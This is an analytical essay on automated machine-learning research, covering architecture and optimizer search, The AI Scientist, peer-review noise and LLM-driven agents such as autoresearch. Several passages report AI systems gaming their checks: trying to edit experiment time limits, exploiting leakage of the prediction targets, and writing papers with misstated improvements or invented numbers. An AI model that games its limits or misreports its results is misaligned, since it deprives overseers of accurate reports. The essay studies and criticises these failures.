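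The extra predictions captured upcoming events, such as large rewards, so the search found something useful that people had not specified. But people had chosen the framework, which was flexible enough to allow new kinds of prediction and smooth enough to improve through many small adjustments. A radically different kind of learning algorithm may lie outside that framework. All the tests were games that came with a score. In many practical problems, the hard part is working out what to reward, and a better learning rule does not help with that.

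### The price of a wider space

The number of candidates in a search space says little about how hard it is to search. The DARTS space contains about 10¹⁸ networks, yet the worst of 214 random ones was over 96 percent accurate. Chen and colleagues give a rough formula for the number of programs with l statements, n_f functions, n_v variables and n_a inputs per statement:

$$n_p = n_f^{\,l}\; n_v^{\,n_a l}$$

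Writing AdamW takes nine statements in their language. With 45 functions, ten variables and two inputs per statement, there are about 10³³ programs of that length. That is a far larger number, but the search is difficult mainly because almost none of these programs are any good.

When good programs are rare, a search has to test many candidates, so each test must be quick. AutoML-Zero could test thousands of programs a second, but only on tiny problems, and its results stayed far behind current practice. Chen and colleagues wanted realistic tests of up to 20 minutes, more than two million times as long, which limited them to 20,000 to 30,000 tests per search. At a rate of one good program in ten million, a search of that size from scratch would almost certainly have found nothing. They therefore almost had to start from AdamW, so the search mainly explored variations on a human design.

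The narrow-space diagnosis is therefore only partly right. The restrictions people placed on the search spaces did exclude better algorithms, but they also supplied knowledge that the searches needed and could not get otherwise. Lenat had run into the same problem when random changes to LISP code failed to produce good heuristics. A more expressive language does not solve this problem, but a better source of changes might. Later systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use a language model to write the changes.

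## Automated scientist projects: from idea to written paper

The searches described so far returned a setting, a network or a piece of code, whereas automated scientist projects aim for a written finding. The approach first worked in biology. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues reported that a robot called Adam had identified what several yeast genes do. Adam studied enzymes that yeast makes but whose genes nobody had found. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) explains that Adam's software looked up the genes for each enzyme in other organisms and then searched for similar genes in yeast. Every hypothesis paired one yeast gene with one class of enzyme, so the possible hypotheses could be listed, which nobody can do in machine learning. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, so 13 enzymes allow at most about 78,000 hypotheses, and the similarity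 search reduced these to 20. The robot then grew yeast strains that lacked the relevant gene, with and without particular nutrients, and confirmed 12 of the 20. It also drew one wrong conclusion, because its model of yeast left out a control mechanism that could explain the same growth pattern.

### The AI Scientist, stage by stage

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, and its academic partners released the first version of The AI Scientist in August 2024. It used a language model at every stage, but a person first had to write a template containing working code that trained a small model within minutes, a plotting script, and one or two example ideas. Lu and colleagues wrote three templates. One trained diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise, on simple two-dimensional shapes. Another trained a small transformer on text such as Shakespeare's plays. The third studied grokking, in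 which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data.

The language model then proposed about 50 ideas per run. Each came with an experimental plan and the model's own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility. To check novelty, the model searched Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and discarded ideas that seemed too close to published work.

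Aider, a coding assistant that also runs on a language model, edited the template to carry out each idea. It ran up to five experiments, taking notes and using the results of each to plan the next. If the code crashed, Aider received the error message and could try again up to four times. It then used its notes to fill in a blank conference paper section by section, and further searches supplied the references. Finally, an automated reviewer based on GPT-4o wrote five reviews following the instructions of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and combined them into a decision to accept or reject.

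Lu and colleagues ran the system with four language models. Added up over the three templates, their results were:

| Language model | Ideas | Ideas it rated novel | Experiments completed | Papers completed | Average review score, by template | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 154 | 146 | 83 | 83 | 3.4–4.1 | $9 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 69 | 45 | 2.9–3.7 | $20 |
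| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 93 | 90 | 3.1–3.3 | $0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 72 | 72 | 2.0–2.3 | $5 |

Human reviewers give the average accepted NeurIPS paper a score of about 6. Lu and colleagues put the cost at $10 to $15 per paper. That cannot include the computing for the experiments, because a run used eight high-end GPUs for about 12 hours, which would cost far more than the $10 total they list for a DeepSeek run. Even with the GPUs included, a paper cost far less than a day of a researcher's time.

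The team's favourite examples had serious faults. One paper proposed splitting a diffusion model into two branches, one for overall shape and one for detail. The numbers in its main table matched the experiment logs, and the idea did improve some results. But the paper described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", and it named the wrong type of GPU. The team also doubted its explanation of why the method worked. On the text template, a few ideas scored well because they let the model see the words it was supposed to predict. When experiments exceeded the time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the limit instead of making the code faster. Lu and colleagues advised readers to treat the papers as hints worth following up and not to take their findings at face value.

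### An independent test

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tried the system on a subject its developers had not prepared. They wrote a template for a simple film recommender and asked for ways to reduce its energy use. The system, running on GPT-4o, produced ten ideas, and the researchers supplied two more as examples.

The AI Scientist's novelty check rated all twelve ideas as novel. One of them, micro-batching, which processes training data in small groups, is a well-known technique. Beel and colleagues had taken their own two examples from existing work, and Semantic Scholar listed papers that used the exact name of one of them. They blame the check's reliance on matching keywords. The check also treated an unsuccessful search as evidence of novelty, so poor search terms made an idea look original.

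Five of the twelve experiments (42 percent) failed because of coding errors. Lu and colleagues' own results with the same language model were slightly worse, as about half of the ideas rated novel never produced a completed experiment. The test therefore doesn't seem to have been unusually harsh, although it covered only one template and one small dataset.

Some of the experiments that ran were also wrong. One tried to save energy by varying the number of parts the data is split into for testing. The code was supposed to try two, three, four and five parts but always used two. It also never reran the standard method for comparison, so the new method appeared to give better results, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible by design. Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers, and one had a section that read "Conclusions Here".

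The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, but it missed the most serious errors. It also rejected nine of ten papers by people, including four that conferences had accepted. Human reviewers had rejected the one paper it recommended.

The fees came to $42, or $6 per paper. People, mainly an undergraduate, spent 25 hours working on the template and the ideas and checking the output, or about 3.5 hours per paper. Installation took another five hours. Beel and colleagues compared the results to the work of an unmotivated student rushing to meet a deadline, but they considered the speed remarkable and expected the technical problems to be solvable.

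### Version 2 and the workshop paper

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the template. The system starts from a broad topic, writes its own code and downloads public datasets. It also replaces the single sequence of experiments with a tree search. Each node is one version of the experiment, with its code, results and charts. At each step, the system picks several nodes and creates a new version of each, repairing code that crashed or refining code that worked. A language model chooses which working nodes to refine based on their scores, how training went and the quality of their charts.

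The search has four stages. The system first gets a basic version running, then tunes the hyperparameters, then runs the main experiments, and finally removes components one at a time to see what each contributes. The best node from each stage becomes the starting point for the next. A second model that can read images rejects unclear or misleading charts, and the system repeats the chosen experiments with different random seeds. No experiment can run for more than an hour, which rules out any question that needs a large model.

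With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading machine learning conference. The workshop, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited papers about ideas that had not worked. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 6 and 7 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the other two scored too low. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as agreed in advance.

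The paper tested whether networks learn to combine familiar parts of arithmetic expressions in new ways if training penalises large changes in their internal representations from one symbol to the next. It found no significant benefit. Reviewers liked the clear negative result but wanted a better reason for expecting the penalty to work. When the team read the code, it found that about 57 percent of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. This overlap is a serious flaw in a paper about generalising to new combinations, and none of the reviewers had access to the evidence for it.

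Nobody edited the text, code or results of the three papers, but people chose what to submit. Two of the papers came from a pool of 25 ideas and the third from a pool of 136. The team ran 30 experimental attempts on the three chosen ideas and picked three of the 37 resulting drafts. The accepted paper was one of 24 drafts on the same idea. Yamada and colleagues compare this selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit, but choosing what deserves attention is a large part of a professor's job. They say they were testing whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, not how often it would.

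The journal version, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, published in *Nature* in March 2026, reports that the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions and the main conference 32 percent. At the workshop's rate, three average submissions would yield about two acceptances, with about a 22 percent chance of at most one. The system had one of its three papers accepted, which is compatible with average workshop quality or somewhat below it. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

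The *Nature* paper also reports that newer language models wrote papers with higher scores, and that larger tree searches helped. Those scores came from the team's automated reviewer, which read only the finished papers. Better models also write more convincingly, so the trend does not show how much of the improvement came from sounder experiments.

### Zochi

A few weeks after the workshop, ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper by Zochi, a system built by the start-up Intology. The paper, *Tempest*, appeared in the main proceedings, which are more selective than a workshop. *Tempest* describes a method that uses tree search to find conversations in which a language model breaks its safety rules. An earlier version had appeared at an ICLR workshop.

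According to Intology's announcement, reposted as *Zochi publishes a paper*, people took part only in preparing the manuscript, typically by making figures, formatting citations and fixing minor problems. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds that people were also involved in internal review and the rebuttal, the reply to reviewers' objections. A good rebuttal can change the reviewers' scores, and writing one requires knowing which criticisms are right. Zochi got further than The AI Scientist, but with more human help at a stage that tests understanding.

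### Good ideas on paper

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford tested idea generation separately in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). Forty-nine language processing researchers each wrote one idea on an assigned topic, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated ideas on the same topics. The team gave all the ideas a similar style to hide who had written them. Then 79 experts wrote 298 reviews, scoring the ideas from 1 to 10.

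The experts' ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty and the model's 5.64. When Si chose the best of the model's ideas by hand, the average rose to 5.81. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, though that difference could be due to chance. Most of the experts had thought of their idea on the spot, so the model was not compared with their best work. Only about 200 of the model's 4,000 ideas on a topic were distinct. Lu and colleagues likewise found that The AI Scientist often produced very similar ideas, even when they switched language models.

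The obvious next question was whether the ideas worked. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 experts each carry out one randomly assigned idea, 24 of them from the model and 19 from people. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. Approximate average scores for these 43 ideas were:

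| | Experts' ideas | Model's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, idea only | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Novelty, after the experiments | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Overall, idea only | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Overall, after the experiments | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas lost their lead on both measures. The experts' ideas finished ahead, but with only 43 projects that difference could be chance. The scores for the model's ideas did fall significantly more than those for the experts' ideas on every measure the team compared. Reviewers who see only a proposal have to guess whether it will work. With a finished paper, they could also judge the results, the choice of comparisons and the amount of computing required.

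Reading a proposal is thus a proxy for testing the idea, and here readers misjudged which source had the better ideas. An automated scientist that scores its own ideas before running any experiments relies on the same kind of proxy. These results are from a 2024 model, and newer models may propose ideas that hold up better, but only experiments can establish that.

### What acceptance by reviewers is worth

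A human reviewer is a stricter judge than a system's own score, but peer review is noisy. NeurIPS measured this in 2014 and 2021 by sending some submissions to two separate committees. In 2021, the decisions on papers that both committees judged were:

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 462 |

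The committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 27 percent. If they had decided at random while accepting the same numbers of papers, they would have disagreed on about 39 percent. A paper that the first committee accepted had a 48 percent chance of being accepted by the second, compared with 17 percent for one that the first had rejected. Reviews therefore carry information, but about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

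This noise matters more when papers are nearly free. Suppose a developer submits ten weak papers to such a conference, each with a 17 percent chance of acceptance. The chance that at least one gets in is

$$1 - (1 - 0.17)^{10} \approx 0.84$$

Ten papers at $15 each cost $150. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer could announce one acceptance and never mention the other nine papers. Sakana's team avoided this problem by reporting all three of its submissions and using only one venue. Readers can interpret an acceptance only if the developer also discloses the rejections and how many drafts people discarded before submitting.

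Automated reviewers have a different weakness. The one in the *Nature* paper matched human reviewers on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers it recognises and the share of rejected papers it recognises. On papers from after its training data ended, it scored

$$\frac{0.83 + 0.48}{2} \approx 0.66$$

The human committees also scored 0.66, but they did better on papers the conference had rejected (0.83) than on those it had accepted (0.48), the reverse of the automated reviewer. The automated reviewer let through 52 percent of the rejected papers, while a second human committee would have let through 17 percent. The automated reviewer is therefore a poor filter for a system that produces many weak papers. If such a system keeps whichever draft scores highest, noise in the scores will make its best paper look better than it is.

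Human reviewers can also miss errors. NeurIPS does not expect them to verify every line, and they may not find a mistake in the code in the few hours they spend on a paper. One of the three workshop reviewers chose a confidence rating that meant they had quite likely not understood central parts of the submission. Acceptance shows that a paper looks like competent work to people in the field. It is weaker evidence that the findings are true, and little indication of how often the system could produce another accepted paper.

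### Which faults later models have cured

The systems of 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. Version 2 had already dropped the template and added a model that could read charts. The coding failures that stopped five of Beel and colleagues' twelve experiments are also much less of an obstacle now. In November 2026, *Scientist World* described agents that turned 1,000 AI papers into working code without human review. The typical project had about 3,800 lines of code and needed less than half an hour on one GPU. In 82 percent of cases, the rebuilt method beat the paper's baselines, the existing methods it was meant to improve on.

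The researchers had screened out papers that were impractical to build, and a published paper already explains what the code should do. The work still needed checking, since for 37 percent of the papers a later agent found a problem serious enough to undo an earlier step. But agents can now also write the code for their own experiments. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests, agents did all the engineering for two open research questions over several days without help, although the scientists already working on those questions rejected both resulting papers.

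Other faults have lasted longer. The *Nature* paper still lists underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations, weak methods and inaccurate citations among the common failures of version 2, even with models from 2025. Some later projects deal with such faults by keeping people in charge of the result. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that helped extend a method for training neural networks without backpropagation. Its developers checked the work thoroughly and edited the manuscript before submitting it to ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, which accepted it for a talk. They present the paper as the work of human researchers who used the system as a tool, and take responsibility for its claims.

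## Which constraint stopped which project

The automated scientists misread their results, but they also ran only very small experiments, so it is unclear which limit held them back more. The older projects pose the same problem. The most useful evidence comes from cases where someone relaxed one constraint and left the others in place.

### Free tests in a narrow space

Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) used more than 100 TPU-years to train about 423,000 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, three times at each of four training lengths, and published every score in *NAS-Bench-101*. An architecture search can now look up a candidate's accuracy in milliseconds instead of training it. However, the search space stayed narrow. A cell has at most five operations of three types, and copies of it always stack in the same pattern.

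More than half of these designs exceed 90 percent accuracy. A cell modelled on ResNet, a human design from 2015, reaches 93.12 percent, and the best cell of all reaches 94.32 percent. (The 94.18 percent given earlier comes from a slightly different way of measuring the best design.) Even a perfect search with unlimited tests could therefore improve on the ResNet cell by only 1.2 percentage points. Hand-designed networks had passed 96 percent by 2017, though part of that lead came from training techniques that Ying and colleagues left out to save compute.

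Simple search methods find near-best designs quickly. Ying and colleagues ran each method 500 times, with enough simulated time to test roughly 5,000 designs per run. Evolution and two methods that model earlier results overtook random search after about 25 designs and matched its final result about five times faster. Only one random draw in 50,000 finds one of the dozen best designs, but more than a third of the space lies within six small changes of at least one of them. Since similar designs tend to score similarly, a search can move towards the best ones through small improvements.

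The far larger DARTS space also left little to gain. Wan and colleagues report a standard deviation in accuracy of only 0.8 percentage points across more than 50,000 of its designs.

### Wide spaces with affordable tests

Random search was less competitive when people built less into the search space. *Hierarchical Representations for Efficient Architecture Search* (2017) combined well-chosen parts, and random search over 200 designs gave very competitive results in one hour. *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (2017) started from single-layer networks and added the rest through random changes. Evolution reached 94.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a random-search control with the same running time and hardware reached 87.3 percent.

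Chen and colleagues, who discovered the Lion optimizer, ran something close to a controlled experiment on the search space. One search could change only the constants in AdamW, which is hyperparameter optimization, while another could rewrite the whole program. Both used the same small tests. The second search found clearly better optimizers on those tests even though the first had four times as much compute, so the narrower space had excluded valuable programs. Adding loops, conditions and new functions to the language brought no further improvement.

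*Primer* (So et al., 2021) went further and searched for language models built from operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Among random programs as long as the transformer's, 78 percent became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. The team judged a search from random programs infeasible, so they started from copies of the transformer and could then evaluate about 25,000 candidates at an average of 1.1 hours each. As the search space widens, the main constraint thus shifts from the space itself to the computing time needed to test candidates.

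### Could any of them have produced the transformer?

The transformer is a good test case because it was the most important new design of the period. Before 2017, the usual translation model was recurrent, reading a sentence one word at a time and updating a memory at each step. Researchers added attention to these models in 2014, and the transformer later kept the attention but removed the recurrence.

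Hyperparameter optimization could not have found attention-based designs, because it only adjusts settings within a given kind of network. Architecture search came closer, but Zoph and Le searched only for convolutional networks for images and recurrent cells for text. Changing the inside of a recurrent cell cannot remove the recurrence around it. For text, ENAS and DARTS also searched only for recurrent cells. *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues, 2026) describes such restrictions as arguably the reason architecture search did not find attention-based designs before people did.

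Even if the search had included the transformer, the test would probably not have shown its value. The Penn Treebank has only about a million words, and large models easily memorise it. With careful regularisation, Transformer-XL, an improved transformer from 2019, reached a perplexity of 54.5 on it, about the same as the best recurrent network. Zoph and Le also rewarded accuracy after a fixed number of passes through the data, so a transformer would have got no credit for training faster by processing all the words of a sentence in parallel, one of its main advantages.

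Larger tests would have helped more than one might expect. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks, at several sizes. Suppose that the avoidable part of the loss falls with training compute C as aC^(−α) for the LSTM and bC^(−β) for the transformer. An LSTM trained with compute C then needs f(C) times as much as a transformer that reaches the same loss:

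$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

Gundlach and colleagues found a larger scaling exponent for the transformer than for the LSTM, so the transformer's compute saving grows with scale, whereas equal exponents would keep it constant. A modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They estimate a 77-fold saving at the compute levels of 2017.

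Even the smallest of these factors is large, and it applies to runs of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, which one 2017 GPU could finish in a few minutes. Part of this factor comes from refinements made after 2017. Still, a small test on a large and varied body of text could have shown that the transformer was promising, though not how important it would become.

The compute needed to test candidates on translation was also within reach. The original base transformer trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs, or four GPU-days. At four GPU-days each, testing 12,800 candidates would have taken 51,200 GPU-days, a little over twice what Zoph and Le used, and shorter tests would have reduced the total. According to *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021), the Evolved Transformer search, which did test candidates on translation, cost up to $150,000.

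The remaining obstacle was thinking of the question. Someone had to suspect that attention without recurrence might work before adding it to the search space, and anyone who suspected this could simply train such a model, as the inventors did. The narrow search space and the missing judgment cannot be separated here, because the designers built the space from what they thought was worth trying.

In principle, program synthesis is not limited to a fixed list of components. AutoML-Zero processed one example at a time and tested its programs on tiny image tasks, so it could not express a transformer efficiently, and its tests did not favor one. Primer's language could express attention, but its search started from a transformer, which already uses attention.

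Woehrle and colleagues have now tried without that head start. They built their search space from basic operations and started the search from random designs. It found capable models for recalling and copying symbols and for modelling simple text. The hand-designed models used for comparison had at most about 20 million weights, and the searched models were restricted to be even smaller.

This weakens the claim that such a search is impossible, but the researchers had the benefit of hindsight. The operations they made available to the search included matrix multiplication and softmax, the two main operations in attention, and they fixed the input and output layers by hand. They also had to write rules to stop candidate networks from accessing the words they were supposed to predict, because evolution would otherwise have favoured networks that did.

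Automated scientists can write any network as code, so the transformer lies within their search space. But we can't fairly test whether they could invent it, because their language models were trained on text about transformers. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before June 2017, and a larger budget than that of The AI Scientist-v2, which limited each experiment to one hour.

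### Two later advances

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most additional compute on bigger models. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, a result known as compute-optimal or Chinchilla scaling. For 100 times the compute, the older rule multiplies the number of weights by about 29 and the amount of text by 3.5, while the newer rule multiplies both by ten.

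Any tuning tool could have searched both quantities, since they are just numbers. The main barrier was the compute needed to test them, and relying on small tests misled people too. Gundlach and colleagues explain that the two rules are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team tried and diverge only in larger models. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models, the largest with 16 billion weights. Someone also had to ask for a rule covering all budgets, because an optimizer returns the best setting for only one.

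Judgment seems to have mattered more for reinforcement learning on reasoning, which OpenAI's o1 made prominent in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in 2025. A language model writes out its reasoning on problems with checkable answers, and training reinforces the attempts that end correctly. The update is related to the one Zoph and Le used for their controller in 2016. The advance came mainly from what people chose to reward and which model they started from. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, though these models use far more compute to answer.

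A cheap test would have been misleading here as well. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts earns a reward is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

A capable model that succeeds on 20 percent of attempts has a 97 percent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but a weak model that succeeds on 0.1 percent has only a 1.6 percent chance. A search that tested the idea on small models would therefore have found almost no successes to reinforce and might have discarded it.

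### Was architecture the wrong thing to search?

A rival explanation is that architecture mattered less than scale and data, so even an unconstrained search for better architectures would have gained little. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues more generally that methods able to exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. The essay suggests that clever architectures offered only small gains, but it isn't an argument against automated research, because Sutton counts search among the methods that scale.

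A retest of changes to the transformer supports this. For *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of proposed changes in one codebase, using a baseline with 223 million weights, and found that most did not help. Those that did were mainly small changes, changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes that had originated in the same codebase. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions, and all six who replied confirmed that the versions were correct. The team deliberately kept the training settings fixed, which may have hurt some designs. But people had invented most of these changes, so failure to transfer is not a weakness specific to automated search.

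Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026) with 19 other changes, most of them newer, in models with 1.2 billion weights. Only two beat the baseline on downstream tests after a correction for the number of comparisons, and one of those two became unstable in every attempt to train it at 3 billion weights. Primer's squared ReLU scored half a percentage point above the baseline, but the gain was not significant after the correction. Another change raised the validation loss by only 2.4 percent but lowered average test accuracy by 16 percentage points. A search that scores candidates by loss or perplexity, as Primer's did, would have rated that design far too highly.

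Architecture did matter. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 percent of that gain, and together with the correction to Kaplan's scaling rule it accounts for 88 percent. The other changes they tested had modest effects that did not grow with scale. They extrapolated the total from models with at most 29 million weights, and it depends heavily on the measured exponents.

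Other estimates differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) credits the transformer with a sevenfold saving in compute, about a fifth of the gains over nine years, although Gundlach and colleagues cite the same work for a factor of 60. The size of the effect is uncertain, but even the lowest figure is larger than the saving from almost any later change to the transformer.

Data may have contributed more to pretraining progress than later changes to the model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained combinations of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the largest architectural change, the switch to transformers. The runs were also small,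 and Patel and Han think that much model research served to make larger runs possible. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most software progress may come from better data or from a few changes whose benefits grow with scale.

The original three constraints already cover much of this rival explanation. Nearly all the searches took their training data as given, so they could not find better data. Gundlach and colleagues point out that changes which help at large scale can look modest or even harmful in small tests, so recognising them takes a lot of compute. The new part of the rival explanation is that there may have been few large improvements left among architectures close to the transformer. This would explain the modest results of the Evolved Transformer and Primer even if their methods were sound.

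### The causes, project by project

The table counts misleading small tests as part of evaluation cost. Its confidence ratings are judgments based on how directly anyone relaxed one constraint while leaving the others unchanged. The evidence is strongest for image architecture search, where evaluation cost fell to zero, and weaker for automated scientists, because their language models improved in several ways at once.

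| Project | Main constraint | Secondary constraint | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter optimization | Narrow search space | Missing judgment | The larger gains on CIFAR-10 came from models and altered photographs that were not on the list | High |
| Image architecture search (NASNet, ENAS, DARTS) | Narrow search space | Evaluation cost | With free tests, the best design in NAS-Bench-101 beats a ResNet-like one by 1.2 points | High |
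| Evolved Transformer and Primer | Evaluation cost | Narrow search space in practice, close to the transformer | Most random programs fail, and the gains shrank in later tests | Low; cannot be separated from a lack of improvements nearby |
| VeLO | Evaluation cost | Narrow search space (form of the update rule) | Speedups disappeared on larger tasks, but later optimizers of other forms transferred from even smaller ones | Low; causes cannot be separated |
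| AM and Eurisko | Missing judgment | Narrow search space in practice | A better language produced meaningful heuristics, but Lenat still had to remove the bad ones | Low; causes cannot be separated |
| AutoML-Zero | Evaluation cost | Narrow search space (no convolution or loops) | Good programs were as rare as one in 10¹², so only tiny tests were affordable | Medium |
| Lion | Evaluation cost | Narrow search space in practice, close to AdamW | Rewriting the program beat tuning its constants, but many programs suited only the small tests | Medium |
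| DiscoRL | Missing judgment | Evaluation cost | It rivalled the best human-designed rules on games, but people still chose the tasks and rewards | Low |
| The AI Scientist | Missing judgment | Evaluation cost | Version 2 dropped the template, but weak methods and an unnoticed data overlap remained | Medium; cannot be fully separated from weak coding |

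## Do language model agents escape narrow search spaces?

A narrow search space was the main limit on hyperparameter optimization and on architecture search for images. Program synthesis had a wide space, but almost none of the programs in it worked. A language model can edit any line of a training program, so its search space is also wide, but many of its edits are sensible because it has learned from a great deal of human code and research.

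In practice the space is narrower than "any line" suggests. If a model's proposals are independent, a change it proposes once in a thousand times has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a hundred experiments. For a change it proposes once in a million times, the chance is about one in ten thousand. Unlike architecture search, which excluded every design outside its predefined space, a language model rules out almost nothing, but it may be so unlikely to propose a strange design that nobody tests it.

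### From FunSearch to autoresearch

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in 2024, used a language model in place of random mutation. People wrote a program with one function left open and a second program to score the result. FunSearch showed the model two earlier versions of the function that had scored well, asked for a better one, ran it, and stored it if it worked. After roughly a million proposals, it found 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three on a line, 16 more than the previous record. The open function was only 10 to 20 lines long, so people still wrote most of the program.

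AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, edits whole files of several hundred lines and needs thousands of proposals instead of millions. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. It also made one routine in the training of Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Google has adopted the faster routine, unlike the results of most earlier searches. However, the routine does the same arithmetic as before and doesn't change the model's design.

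In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which applies the same idea to the training of a small language model with about 50 million weights. An agent may change anything in one training script, including the architecture, the optimizer and the size of the model. Each version trains for five minutes on one GPU. The score is bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. If a version improves the score, the next edit starts from it. The agent may not edit a separate file that prepares the data and computes the score. That rule prevents cheating, but it also keeps the training text fixed, as in most earlier searches.

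A language model's edits work far more often than random ones, as the logs of a similar project show. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents edited three public training recipes without human help during the search. Of 1,197 trials, 637 ran and met all the limits, and 45 improved on the best recipe so far, or about one in 27 trials. In the easiest test of AutoML-Zero, one random program in ten million was acceptable. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the agents started from good recipes and AutoML-Zero from nothing, but a gap of more than five orders of magnitude is large even allowing for that.

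### Fourteen settings or the whole script

Autoresearch made it possible to run old and new methods on the same problem. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare nine methods. The team included Frank Hutter, whose group built auto-sklearn. Their software collected the 14 constants that the Autoresearch script defines in capital letters, such as the number of layers and several learning rates. The team then chose a range for each.

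Every method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU and ran three times with different random seeds. The classical methods included TPE, a form of Bayesian optimization, and CMA-ES, which samples candidates around its current best guess and adjusts the sampling distribution as results arrive. The language models either picked values for the same 14 settings or rewrote the script. All methods started from a score of about 0.991.

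| Method | What it could change | Best score, mean of three runs | Standard deviation | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole script | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Whole script | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
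| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Whole script | 0.9826 | 0.0004 | 3% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that editing code narrows the gap to the classical methods without closing it. For Opus 4.6 that is too strong. Its mean score was 0.0002 worse than TPE's, and with three runs each, the standard error of that difference is about

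$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0019^2 + 0.0027^2}{3}} \approx 0.0019$$

The gap is a tenth of its standard error, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. A tie is still a disappointing result for the agent. Opus could edit the whole script, including the 14 settings TPE tuned, so the best candidate available to it was at least as good as the best one available to TPE.

The two rows for Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, come closer to testing the search space itself. When Qwen could only choose values for the 14 settings, it kept making tiny changes near its starting point and finished behind random search. The same model did clearly better when it could rewrite the script. The wider space therefore helped, but only a capable model could use it. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights made no progress by editing code, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's code crashed in about nine of ten trials.

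The best result came from Centaur, a hybrid by Ferreira and colleagues. CMA-ES proposes every candidate, but in 30 percent of trials a language model receives the proposal, the recent results and the shape of the distribution CMA-ES samples from, and can change the proposal. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model replaced them with 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and switched every layer to a form of attention that needs less memory. The trial set a new best score for that run.

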